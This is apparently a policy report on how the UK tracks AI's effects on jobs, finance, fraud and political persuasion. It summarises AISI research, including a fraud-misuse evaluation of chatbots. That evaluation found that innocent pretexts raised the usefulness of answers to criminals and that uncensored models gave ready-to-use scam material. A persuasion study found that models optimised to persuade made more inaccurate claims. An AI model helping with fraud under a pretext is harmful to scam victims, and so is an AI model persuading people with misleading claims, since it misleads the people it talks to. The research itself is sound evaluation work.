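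| **All four** | **+25%** | **No clear change** | **+61%** |

"No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant. The average gain in quality is therefore better established than any gain in speed, which was clear only for the fourth activity.

The 61% is the most eye-catching figure and needs the most care. Points per minute is the score divided by the time taken, so anyone can work out roughly what change in time the two averages imply:

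1.25 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.78

People with AI apparently took about 22% less time, but AISI could not rule out that this was due to chance. If AI saved no time, the productivity gain would be 25%, the same as the gain in quality. The measure also treats 10 points in 5 minutes as equal to 20 points in 10 minutes, even though an accountant who gets half of a tax return right in half the usual time is not as productive as one who gets it all right in the usual time.

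AISI attributes the lack of a clear gain in planning to the exercise asking for open-ended proposals, which it says AI handles less well than questions with definite answers. That may be right, but human and AI graders also agreed least on this exercise (0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the others), and inconsistent marks make a real gain harder to detect. The sample was also small. If each person did one exercise, about 60 people did each one with AI and 60 without. AISI calls the results preliminary.

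### From a task to the economy

AISI presents the pilot as the basis of a framework for estimating AI's effects on the whole economy. The framework treats a job as a bundle of tasks, so in principle researchers can measure AI's effect on each kind of task, estimate how much of each occupation it makes up, and add up the results across occupations. AISI notes that its four activities occur in all 412 of Britain's official occupational groups. But an activity can occur in every job and still take up little of the working day. The same activity can also differ between jobs. Security guards and chemists both monitor their surroundings, for example, but AISI's exercise may not resemble the work of either.

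A rough calculation shows how much a gain can shrink on the way up. Suppose that interpreting information takes a quarter of the average worker's time, and that AI cuts this time by 42%, as in the pilot. According to the January assessment, about one in five firms used or planned to use AI, and fewer than a third of employees in adopting firms used it. If all firms were the same size, the saving across the economy would be at most:

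0.25 × 0.42 × 0.20 × 0.33 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7% of working time

The saving shrinks mostly because adoption is low, so it could grow quickly if more people used AI. It would also be larger if the calculation accounted for higher adoption among big firms.

Saving time does not necessarily increase output. A council planning officer might write reports in half the time, but if the committee that decides on applications still meets once a month, nobody gets permission to build any sooner. Better quality is even harder to convert into output, because a firm that sends a clearer letter has still sent only one.

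Whether anyone loses a job depends on how much more of the product customers want. Suppose a firm employs ten translators and AI lets each of them translate 25% more:

| Change in demand for translation | Translators needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10 ÷ 1.25 = 8 |
| 25% more | 12.5 ÷ 1.25 = 10 |
| 50% more | 15 ÷ 1.25 = 12 |

The same productivity gain can eliminate two translators' jobs or create two new ones. AISI's experiment can't show which would happen because it included no customers.

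Evidence from firms and whole economies suggests that much of the gain is lost, at least for now. The UK government lists studies in which AI made particular tasks between 20% and 59% faster, but the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. In a DSIT survey, 56% of firms using AI reported higher productivity, but these were the firms' own estimates. The unit found little robust evidence that firms which adopt more AI become more productive overall. In the United States, Carollo and colleagues judged the effects on the labour market to be "small and somewhat mixed" so far.

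AISI accepts that it cannot say whether its results mean higher productivity across whole occupations. It is now adding more activities and plans to give the same exercises to AI agents working with minimal human input. The agent tests should reveal more about displacement than the pilot, which measured only how well AI helps people who are still doing the work.

### What the AI Economics Institute is

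Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced the institute in her Mais Lecture in March 2026. She wanted it to monitor AI's effects on productivity and jobs, according to AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*. The institute launched on 8 June as a joint research organisation of the Treasury and DSIT, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). It absorbed the Future of Work Unit and its existing work.

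The institute is separate from AISI but modelled on it, as a specialist body inside government that is free to move quickly and hire from outside the civil service. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT and former chief economist of the IMF. A director and a chief economist were to run the work, but the launch paper did not name them.

In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) plans a much broader research programme than the unit's, covering profits, trade, competition between firms and the division of income between workers and owners, as well as jobs. The institute's first function is to gather data and give departments dashboards that track AI adoption and its effects by region, sector and demographic group. Its second is to build models and scenarios of what AI might do to the economy. The institute acknowledges that existing models rest on untested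 assumptions, including about how easily AI can substitute for workers and about how demand responds, which the translators' jobs depended on.

The institute promises to avoid work that universities or companies could do equally well. By that standard, access to government records is the best reason for it to exist. It is exploring what data it could use from the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, and from the Office for National Statistics. If it could link payroll records to firms' use of AI, it could study the relationship between the two, which American researchers have had to guess at from exposure scores. AISI's pilot meets the standard less well, because a university could also have recruited 500 people online and given half of them a chatbot.

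In July 2026, within weeks of the launch, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. That fact sheet did not specify which department would take over DSIT's half of the AI Economics Institute. But the new chancellor, John Healey, has kept the institute and plans to open it to cooperation with other G7 countries, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

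At Budget 2026 Healey gave the institute £23 million. Shortly before, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had promised £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and industry. If this is the same money, the £23 million will last a little over two years. The same package included an extra £120 million for AISI, about five times the institute's funding, described mainly as paying for technical standards and tests of new AI systems. AISI also studies AI's effects on people, so the gap between spending on model testing and on monitoring effects is smaller than it looks from these figures, but the government is clearly spending more on the models.

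### Asking British companies for data

In June 2026 the government also asked businesses how AI was affecting their workforces. It wanted aggregated information on changes in roles, skills, job quality and headcount, according to the law firm CMS's *AI and the workforce* (2026). Taking part is voluntary, but some firms worry that the government will later demand more.

The UK government initially reported that more than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, had agreed to share data. Its *Government to partner with tech companies trade unions and industry leaders* gives the number as more than 30. Even the higher number is tiny compared with the samples statistics offices use, and companies proud of how they treat their staff have more reason to volunteer than companies that are quietly cutting jobs.

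The UK government's *AI adoption insights agreement* is vague about what signatories will share. They promise aggregated data on AI adoption, which "may include" examples of how they use AI, support their staff and are redesigning their work. The list does not include hires, departures or headcount. BT announced in 2023 that it would cut 55,000 jobs by 2030 and that AI would directly replace 10,000 of them, but it could meet its commitment by describing its training courses.

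The companies agreed to meet again after six months, around December 2026, to review progress. That meeting would be a good time to agree on a short standard table, with the number of junior staff hired each quarter near the top.

The institute has two other private sources. It inherited the unit's agreement with LinkedIn for data on skills and the job market. In a joint statement with the institute, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also promise to share insights about how people in Britain use AI, partly by "building on data and analysis already published". Like the American agreements, the statement depends on the companies' goodwill, but the British institute has an advantage because it may be able to compare what they report with the government's own records.

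### "Little evidence", and no Plan B

In November the Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked the Department for Work and Pensions what ministers had discussed about AI's effect on entry-level jobs. Andrew Western's reply for the department, published on 16 November in the UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), did not describe any discussions. He wrote that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today" and that the government was "actively monitoring" for future changes.

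Western's statement is defensible if replacing workers means dismissing people and giving their work to software. It is less reassuring about entry-level jobs, which were the subject of the question, because firms can hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone. Vickers reports research from King's College London finding that British firms highly exposed to AI cut junior positions by 5.8% and became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. These results don't prove that AI was responsible, and a higher tax on employing people is another possible explanation. London employers have told the Institute for the Future of Work, which helped AISI design its pilot, that increased national insurance contributions already make them think twice about hiring beginners, and that AI is a tempting alternative. The two causes may reinforce each other, which makes it hard to say how many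 jobs either would have eliminated alone.

The sharper disagreement is about what the government would do if the evidence changed. In the February debate, Lord Pitkeathley complained that the government appeared not to have tested a scenario in which AI destroys jobs much faster than it creates them. Lord Leong responded by citing the plan to give 10 million workers AI skills. The Tony Blair Institute had already modelled such cases, Vickers reports. In its most likely scenario, nearly 1.5 million people lose their jobs gradually, with extra redundancies peaking at about 100,000 a year around 2040. In its worst scenario, three million people lose their jobs, and extra redundancies peak at 274,000 a year in the mid-2030s.

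In *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*, written in June, Roa Powell urged ministers to accept that an AI powerful enough to greatly boost the economy could also disrupt the labour market, but credited the government with taking AI's technical progress seriously.

Liz Kendall is the most awkward critic because she launched the unit. In June, as technology secretary, she promised in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* that "our plan for AI will help people through the jobs transition". By 30 November she was out of office, and she wrote in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) that AI had not been a top priority for the government. She called its effect on jobs arguably a more immediate concern than the existential risks, and proposed that every department name an AI minister and publish a strategy.

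Freedman (2026), in *What's Plan B?*, takes up another of Kendall's points, that Alan Milburn's recent report on youth unemployment assumes there will be plenty of jobs for young people. Freedman writes that Milburn acknowledges AI could have a big impact but has no Plan B if it does. Burnham's remarks lend this some support. On the day Kendall's post appeared, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had.

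The government does offer free AI training to every adult, and it is developing apprenticeships and work placements in AI. In October it was also looking for a Downing Street adviser to prepare for AI's effects on the workforce, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). But these measures mostly help people find work or use AI at work. They would do much less for someone whose occupation was shrinking everywhere, particularly if there were few other jobs to retrain for.

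### Indicators without triggers

In January the unit proposed six groups of indicators: AI capabilities, the spread of AI through businesses, changes within jobs, differences between groups and regions, the wider economy, and new kinds of work. Neither the assessment nor the institute's prospectus ties any of them to a response. For example, the government has not promised to spend more on helping young people if youth employment falls to a particular level.

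The change from unit to institute may have widened this gap. The unit's job included advising on when new policies were needed, whereas the AI Economics Institute says it is "not a policy-setting body" and leaves decisions to departments. Keeping research separate from policy is reasonable because it makes the results easier to trust, but some department still has to decide in advance what it would do with them. Publication is also uncertain, because the unit made its updates on the indicators subject to agreement across government, and the institute has promised to publish only selected analysis.

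A trigger could be simple. In 2025 the government announced guaranteed paid work for young people who had spent 18 months on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, without earning or learning. It could decide now to cut the wait to six months if employment of under-25s in occupations highly exposed to AI fell 10% further than in other occupations and stayed there for two quarters. Officials could then set up the places beforehand instead of designing a scheme during a crisis.

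Such a trigger could raise a false alarm. The 44% fall in the number of young programmers in 2024 might well have set it off, and nobody knows how much of that fall AI caused. How much a false alarm matters depends on the response. A young person without a job needs help whether the cause is AI, national insurance or a recession, so the government could act without knowing the cause. But the Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan has suggested taxing businesses for each AI agent that does work people used to do, and the government would need the evidence of cause that its unit said was missing to collect that tax.

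## The UK AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience team

AISI's Societal Resilience team was already studying how people use AI when the Future of Work Unit opened. It is the closest thing Britain has to a general programme for monitoring AI's effects, although AISI mostly tests models.

### From testing models to studying their use

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between then prime minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Sunak recalls them saying AI's abilities were accelerating, with consequences for jobs and government as well as national security. Sunak announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit, and within three months its researchers had begun testing models before release.

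AISI first supported work on AI's wider effects through grants. In October 2024 it offered up to £200,000 per project for research on "systemic AI safety", which concerns the institutions and infrastructure around AI models. It announced 20 winners in April 2025.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had already renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other government programmes would handle. It would keep working on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and on whether AI models might cause harm without anyone misusing them. Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring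 push* (2025) includes copyright among the dropped subjects and reports a backlash from the fact-checking organisation Full Fact.

This remit covers some social harms but not others, regardless of how many people they affect. AISI could study a criminal's use of a chatbot to defraud pensioners, but another programme would handle a recruitment system that unfairly rejects older applicants.

The new remit still allowed research on harms that involve no attacker. In May 2025 AISI's *Our Research Agenda* introduced Societal Resilience as "a new research activity for 2025". AISI planned to model risks including overreliance on AI, unstable markets, unreliable outputs that endanger health, and labour market changes that threaten the economy.

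### Four priorities

By July AISI had narrowed the list to four:

| Priority | What AISI fears |
|---|---|
| Critical overreliance | People who run power grids, supply chains or telecommunications depend so heavily on AI that its errors cause accidents or widespread failures |
| Emotional dependence | Users, especially young or vulnerable people, become unhealthily attached to humanlike chatbots and easier to manipulate |
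| Fraud and crime | Criminals produce more convincing scams, faster and on a larger scale |
| Financial instability | AI agents react to one another in financial markets and set off a crash or a shortage of cash |

To qualify, a risk had to come from current or near-term AI systems and be capable of causing serious harm. The team also had to believe it could track and reduce the harm.

Job losses could arguably have passed all these tests, but AISI listed the labour market as a broader interest, along with the information ecosystem and the use of AI in schools, health care and the justice system. This may be because other parts of government already collected employment data, while nobody was counting AI agents.

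AISI divides the team's work into mapping how people use AI, measuring who is vulnerable, building monitoring systems and testing remedies. For payments by AI agents, mapping would show how many agents can make payments, and for whom. Measuring vulnerability would identify the banks or customers that a wave of automatic withdrawals would hurt most. A monitoring system would repeat the count every month and flag a sudden rise. Researchers could then test whether asking a person to confirm large transfers prevents losses without making the agents useless. The team's published research on payments has got furthest with mapping.

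### Counting what AI agents can do

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that carries out several steps on its own, such as finding a flight, booking it and adding it to a calendar. It acts through tools, small programs that connect it to a browser, a calendar or a bank account. Many developers connect these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* compares to a universal plug. Because developers often publish packages of MCP tools, called servers, researchers can count them without asking a company for data.

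Merlin Stein, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal for monitoring AI after release, did this for AISI. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) began with 73,338 possible servers from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and the Smithery registry. Stein then removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had bookmarked, and entries that were not working servers, which left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. Developers created them between November 2024 and February 2026.

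A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, analyse it, or change something outside the agent. It also matched each tool to a task in the O\*NET database. People with postgraduate degrees in machine learning checked samples and agreed with Claude's sorting by function 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein collected monthly downloads from two software registries, which had figures for about a fifth of the servers.

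Most of the tools (67%) were for software development and other IT work, and servers for this work received 90% of downloads. The share of downloads for tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because of tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

The finding of most interest to financial regulators is that the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Claude graded each server's payment abilities, from displaying invoices to sending money directly, as some cryptocurrency tools can.

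That is a 34-fold increase, but the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers seem to have grown at about the same rate as agent tools overall. Some of the 1,578 were probably mislabeled, since human reviewers agreed with Claude's payment labels only 83% of the time. If Claude mislabeled 3% of the servers that cannot make payments as payment servers, more than 500 of the 1,578 would be errors.

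Stein also found that high-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than the general pattern across occupations would predict. That pattern is a poor benchmark, though, because a job's stakes explain only about 3% of the variation in how many tools it has.

### What a download leaves out

A download shows that someone installed a server, perhaps only to try it. The figures also count each download once for every tool on the server. Suppose a browser server has one tool for reading pages and nine for clicking, typing and submitting forms. Each download adds one to the count for reading and nine to the count for action, even if the agent only reads. A few popular browser servers could therefore account for much of the rise in action tools without agents taking many more actions than before.

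The data exclude tools that companies build for themselves and connectors built into products such as Claude's chat app. Stein thinks the downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what businesses use every day.

That can help with early warning. A programmer published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude the following April, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. A regulator watching the public servers would have had four to eight months' notice, though one example does not show how often this works.

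The method may not stay useful for long. A browser tool can pay a bill or check the weather, and its download record doesn't show which it did. Agents may also start writing their own tools as needed, without publishing them. AI already helped write 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

### The Bank of England's part

Stein's count was part of a trial monitoring project with the Bank of England, meant to help anticipate dangers such as bank runs caused by AI agents. If a million savers had agents that all used the same language model, a worrying report about a bank could lead every agent to move its owner's savings elsewhere within seconds. The bank would run out of cash, although it might have survived if its customers had taken several days to decide. Better alignment would not prevent such a run, because each agent would be doing what its owner wanted.

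Stein acknowledges that such dangers are still mostly theoretical. Counting payment tools can't show whether agents would act together, because that depends on how they respond to the same news. The Bank is working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when trading agents would herd, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability to the House of Commons Treasury Committee.

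The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority also survey financial firms about AI every two years, and the Bank's supervisors discuss AI with the banks and insurers they oversee. AISI mainly contributes by examining tools from developers the Bank does not regulate, including makers of cryptocurrency software. The Bank talks to some unregulated firms, but it would be hard to learn about thousands of small software projects that way.

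No published policy appears to be based on the count so far. On 1 April 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded that financial firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system. It asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank, which regulates banks, has at least seen the research through its collaboration with AISI. Breeden's letter mentions that collaboration but does not connect the committee's request to Stein's findings.

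The Treasury can designate a technology company as a "critical third party", which puts its services to banks under the regulators' oversight. It had designated none by April, more than a year after the powers took effect. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused". The Treasury minister Lucy Rigby expected the first decisions later in the year. Breeden has since warned that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, and better monitoring would not by itself supply rules that were.

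### Asking chatbots to help with fraud

Fraud is hard to count because criminals conceal it, and incident reports seldom identify the AI model involved. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, instead measured how much help a criminal could get from a chatbot. Their scenarios covered romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, and they asked law enforcement and policy experts to check that the scenarios were realistic.

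Each test was a conversation of 12 fixed prompts, covering every stage of a fraud from planning to reaching more victims. The user either admitted wanting to commit a crime or asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a talk on security. The researchers ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models and repeated each one five times.

Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured whether an answer contained material a criminal could use. "Information access" measured whether it gathered information better than an ordinary web search. On actionability, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. On information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2.

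The innocent pretext raised the average actionability score by 0.86 points. Simple jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards, made no clear difference. Two of the 14 models were "uncensored", meaning that someone had retrained them to remove their safeguards, and these were more helpful to criminals:

| Share of answers scoring 4 or more | All 14 models | Two uncensored models |
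|---|---|---|
| Actionability (material ready to use) | 5.6% | 22.5% |
| Information access (detailed specialist guidance) | 7.5% | 10.7% |

AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, attributes the high scores almost entirely to open models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's figures make that doubtful. If each model had supplied an equal share of the answers, the two uncensored models would account for a little over half of the high scores on actionability and only about a fifth of those on information access. Mistral Medium, which was not one of the uncensored models, had the highest predicted score for information access under the innocent pretext.

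The averages also matter less to a criminal than to a researcher, because a criminal can pick the most obliging model and try again. If an uncensored model gives ready-to-use material 22.5% of the time, the chance of getting some in five independent attempts is:

1 − 0.775⁵ ≈ 0.72, or 72%

Because a model may fail at the same request every time, real attempts are not independent, and the true figure is probably lower. But such models are free to download, and safeguards on commercial chatbots do not restrict them, so this kind of fraud could continue even if every leading developer solved alignment.

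Mai and colleagues tested only text, but many reported cases of AI fraud involve fake pictures or video. They had no comparison group using a search engine, so they relied on experts to judge what a search would find. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and by September 2026 AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra. More skilful attackers would probably have got more help from the models.

AISI files this paper under Societal Resilience, but it is a model test. Romance fraud costs people in Britain about £106 million a year, and chatbot conversations cannot show how much of that AI causes. To find out, researchers would need details of actual cases from police, banks and victims. As a step in this direction, AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes software that searches anonymised, openly available usage data for signs of misuse, which could at least show what some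 offenders are trying to do. AISI also agreed in February 2026 to study voice AI with the company ElevenLabs, which may help with one of the gaps left by the text-only tests.

### Overreliance and the Microsoft partnership

Critical overreliance comes first on the team's list, but AISI has published little about it. No post on AISI's blog between the team's launch and late October 2026 has a title or summary about overreliance in power grids, supply chains or telecommunications. AISI has studied whether people follow a chatbot's advice, but that work concerns individuals rather than the operators of such systems.

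Unpublished work may exist. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. A study of how a power grid might fail would probably be kept secret. Overreliance is also hard to measure from outside, because a count of AI tools in control rooms would not show whether the staff could still manage without them. Researchers could switch the AI off during a drill and compare the staff's performance with their performance before it arrived, as the study of doctors did with their ability to find tumours. They would need the operator's permission and, ideally, a measurement from before the AI was introduced.

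A partnership with Microsoft may give the team better access to evidence on emotional dependence. In May 2026, AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* announced joint research on "how conversational AI systems interact with users in sensitive contexts". Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes this research in almost the same words. The rest of the partnership covers tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards.

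AISI's announcement includes no terms for sharing data. The partnership would be most valuable if researchers could see how real conversations develop over months, which a short experiment with volunteers cannot show. If Microsoft supplies only a model to test, the researchers will learn how the model responds to a distressed user but not how often distressed users turn to it or what happens to them afterwards.

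### Why a security institute?

AISI does not appear to publish the team's size or budget. In spring 2026 the whole institute had about 100 employees, according to The New York Times, and £360 million in government funding. Its blog gives a crude idea of how the institute divides its work. Of roughly 40 posts between January and late October 2026, three report findings on AI agents' tools, fraud or productivity at work. Most of the others concern model testing, including cyberattacks, biology and testing methods. Posts vary greatly in how much work they represent, and a separate Human Influence team studies persuasion and emotional attachment, so the count is not an estimate of the team's share of the budget.

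The best reason to keep the team at AISI is the institute's technical staff. Stein's study required someone who understood how agents connect to tools, could build a classifier for 177,000 tools, and knew which kinds of download the data missed. AISI can pay most specialists up to £145,000 a year, which is low compared with AI companies, but it has attracted people from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers also test new models with the developers' cooperation, so they may learn what agents can do before a statistics office has drafted a survey about them.

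AISI's ties to developers help less with problems that changing the model can't fix. If AISI finds a way to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax, it tells the developer, which can strengthen the safeguards. But no developer can fix a bank run caused by a million agents acting sensibly, or restore the skills of engineers who have stopped practising. AISI has to get its findings on these subjects to regulators and employers, and it cannot make them act.

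AISI also has no regulatory powers and cannot compel companies to provide data, which affects what it chooses to study. Stein could count public tools without anyone's permission, but not the private tools inside banks, which matter more for financial stability. The Bank of England can question the firms it supervises. The Office for National Statistics can legally require businesses to answer some of its surveys and has long experience of drawing representative samples. Neither knows AI models as well as AISI does, and a regulator studies only what falls within its own objectives.

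The work with the Bank suggests a sensible division of labour, in which AISI develops a way to measure something new and a body with legal powers takes over once the measurement is worth repeating. Stein similarly recommends counting public tools for early exploration, then using surveys, interviews and usage data. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority could, for example, ask firms in their next survey how many payments agents make without human approval. Measuring fraud would need a similar arrangement with the police and the banks, which hold the records of actual losses.

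Handing over established measurements would also protect them from changes in AISI's remit. Kyle dropped bias as a subject of the institute's work by ministerial decision, and a later minister could drop societal resilience the same way. A regular survey run by a regulator would be somewhat safer, though the Census Bureau's renaming of AI shows that it could still be altered.

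## AISI's experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how far 19 language models could move British adults' opinions on 707 political positions in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). The team came from AISI and four universities. Their experiments had 76,977 participants, compared with 500 in AISI's productivity pilot.

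The researchers wanted to know how a model's size, training, instructions and knowledge of the user affect how persuasive it is. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* said there was little evidence at the time that anyone was using chatbots maliciously to persuade people on a large scale, but AISI thought this might change as the technology improved.

### How the experiments worked

The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with participants recruited through Prolific, according to the paper's 2025 preprint. They randomly assigned each participant a political position on a subject such as housing, immigration or national security, and participants rated their agreement with it on a three-question scale from 0 to 100.

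The researchers then randomly chose whether each participant would have a persuasive conversation and, if so, with which model. They also randomized which of eight sets of instructions the model followed and whether it received information about the participant. People had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. On average, they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, although they would have earned the same fee for leaving after two turns. Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions again.

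Persuasion is the difference between the groups' average ratings at the end. Suppose both groups start at 50 on a proposal to build more council housing. People in the comparison group finish at 51, perhaps because answering twice made them think, and people who talked to the persuasive chatbot finish at 60.4:

60.4 − 51 = 9.4 percentage points

The average effect in the study was also 9.4 points. The researchers adjusted for people's first ratings, since random assignment can leave one group slightly more favourable from the start.

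These points measure agreement, so an average of 9.4 does not mean that 9.4% of people changed their minds, let alone their votes. It could mean that everyone moved by 9.4 points, or that about one person in five moved by 50 points and the rest stayed where they were.

The study both tests models and measures their effects on people. The researchers chose the models, wrote their instructions and compared their scores, as they would when testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but these scores measured changes in people's opinions. Because the researchers arranged every conversation, the results show how chatbots can affect opinions but don't measure their current effect on the public.

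### What made the models more persuasive

| What the researchers varied | Persuasion without it, points | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| Model scale: ten times the computing power in initial training (predicted) | 10.6 | +1.6 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 7.3 | +2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, mostly commercial models | 9.8 | +0.6 |
| Prompting: an instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.3 |
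| Personalisation: information about the user | 8.5 | +0.4 |

The persuasion training in the table used a reward model, a second model trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict what would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The researchers also tried training open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, but this brought no clear gain.

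The figures in the paper's summary look larger because they are relative changes. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive, which is the rise from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that later training and prompting matter more than size. For commercial models, the evidence on training comes largely from comparing two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. But OpenAI keeps its training methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell which change was responsible. The researchers' own method added only 0.6 points to models that developers had already trained extensively, less than the predicted gain from a tenfold increase in scale.

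The evidence that training increases persuasiveness is stronger for open models. Adding the reward model raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A government that tested only the leading companies' newest models would miss models like this one.

Personalisation had the smallest effect, despite years of worry about campaigns tailoring messages to individual voters. The researchers gave some models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some tests also their age, education and party. This never increased persuasion by more than one point, although a gain that small could still matter to a campaign that reached millions of people.

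### More facts, and more false ones

The most persuasive models made many fact-checkable claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values was less persuasive.

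The researchers randomised the chatbot's instructions rather than the number of claims it made, so the instruction to use facts may also have worked in other ways, for example by making the chatbot sound more expert. But training that increased persuasion also tended to increase the number of claims, and the groups whose views changed more also reported learning more. This is fairly good evidence that much of the persuasive effect comes from information.

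A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. For the newer GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told it to use facts and evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personalisation. The effect rose from 9.4 to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in a typical condition. The approximate number of inaccurate claims per conversation was therefore:

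Typical condition: 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9

Most persuasive conditions: 22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 6.8

The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model that supplies many facts may run out of reliable ones and use weaker material. Fact-checking would not solve the whole problem, because "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission", as David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

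Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that AI could outdo even elite human persuaders, because a chatbot can produce facts almost instantly. AI has since done so in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study whose human competitors included four world champion debaters.

### A month later

When the researchers contacted people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained. An initial shift of 9 points would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points. That is still a lot for a nine-minute conversation, but the one-month figure is the better one for estimating the effect on an election unless the conversation takes place just before people vote.

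Opinions also matter less to politics if people do not act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether chatbots could persuade people to act. The study involved 14,779 British adults and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

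A persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, or about 20 more signatures for every 100 participants. Instructing the chatbots to use facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the least effective of the eight at producing signatures, though it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 points. The chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who had opposed the petition, but won signatures mainly from people who already supported it.

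Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures. Their main comparison had only 15 conditions, so it could have failed to detect a moderate correlation. Even so, a government that tracked only opinions might miss a campaign that got many more of its supporters to act without changing anyone's mind.

### What British voters asked chatbots

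In all these experiments the researchers paid people to talk about politics. To find out how many voters do so by choice, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, another AISI study, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the British general election of July 2024. Of the 1,024 who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about current affairs or political issues in the previous four weeks. That is about 13% of all eligible voters:

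1,024 × 0.32 ÷ 2,499 ≈ 0.13

The 13% includes anyone who asked a chatbot about the news, so it is an upper estimate of how many used one to help them choose a party. On a separate question that listed sources of political information, only 9% chose chatbots, compared with 54% who chose television. Someone who asked a chatbot one question about a news story might not think of it as a source.

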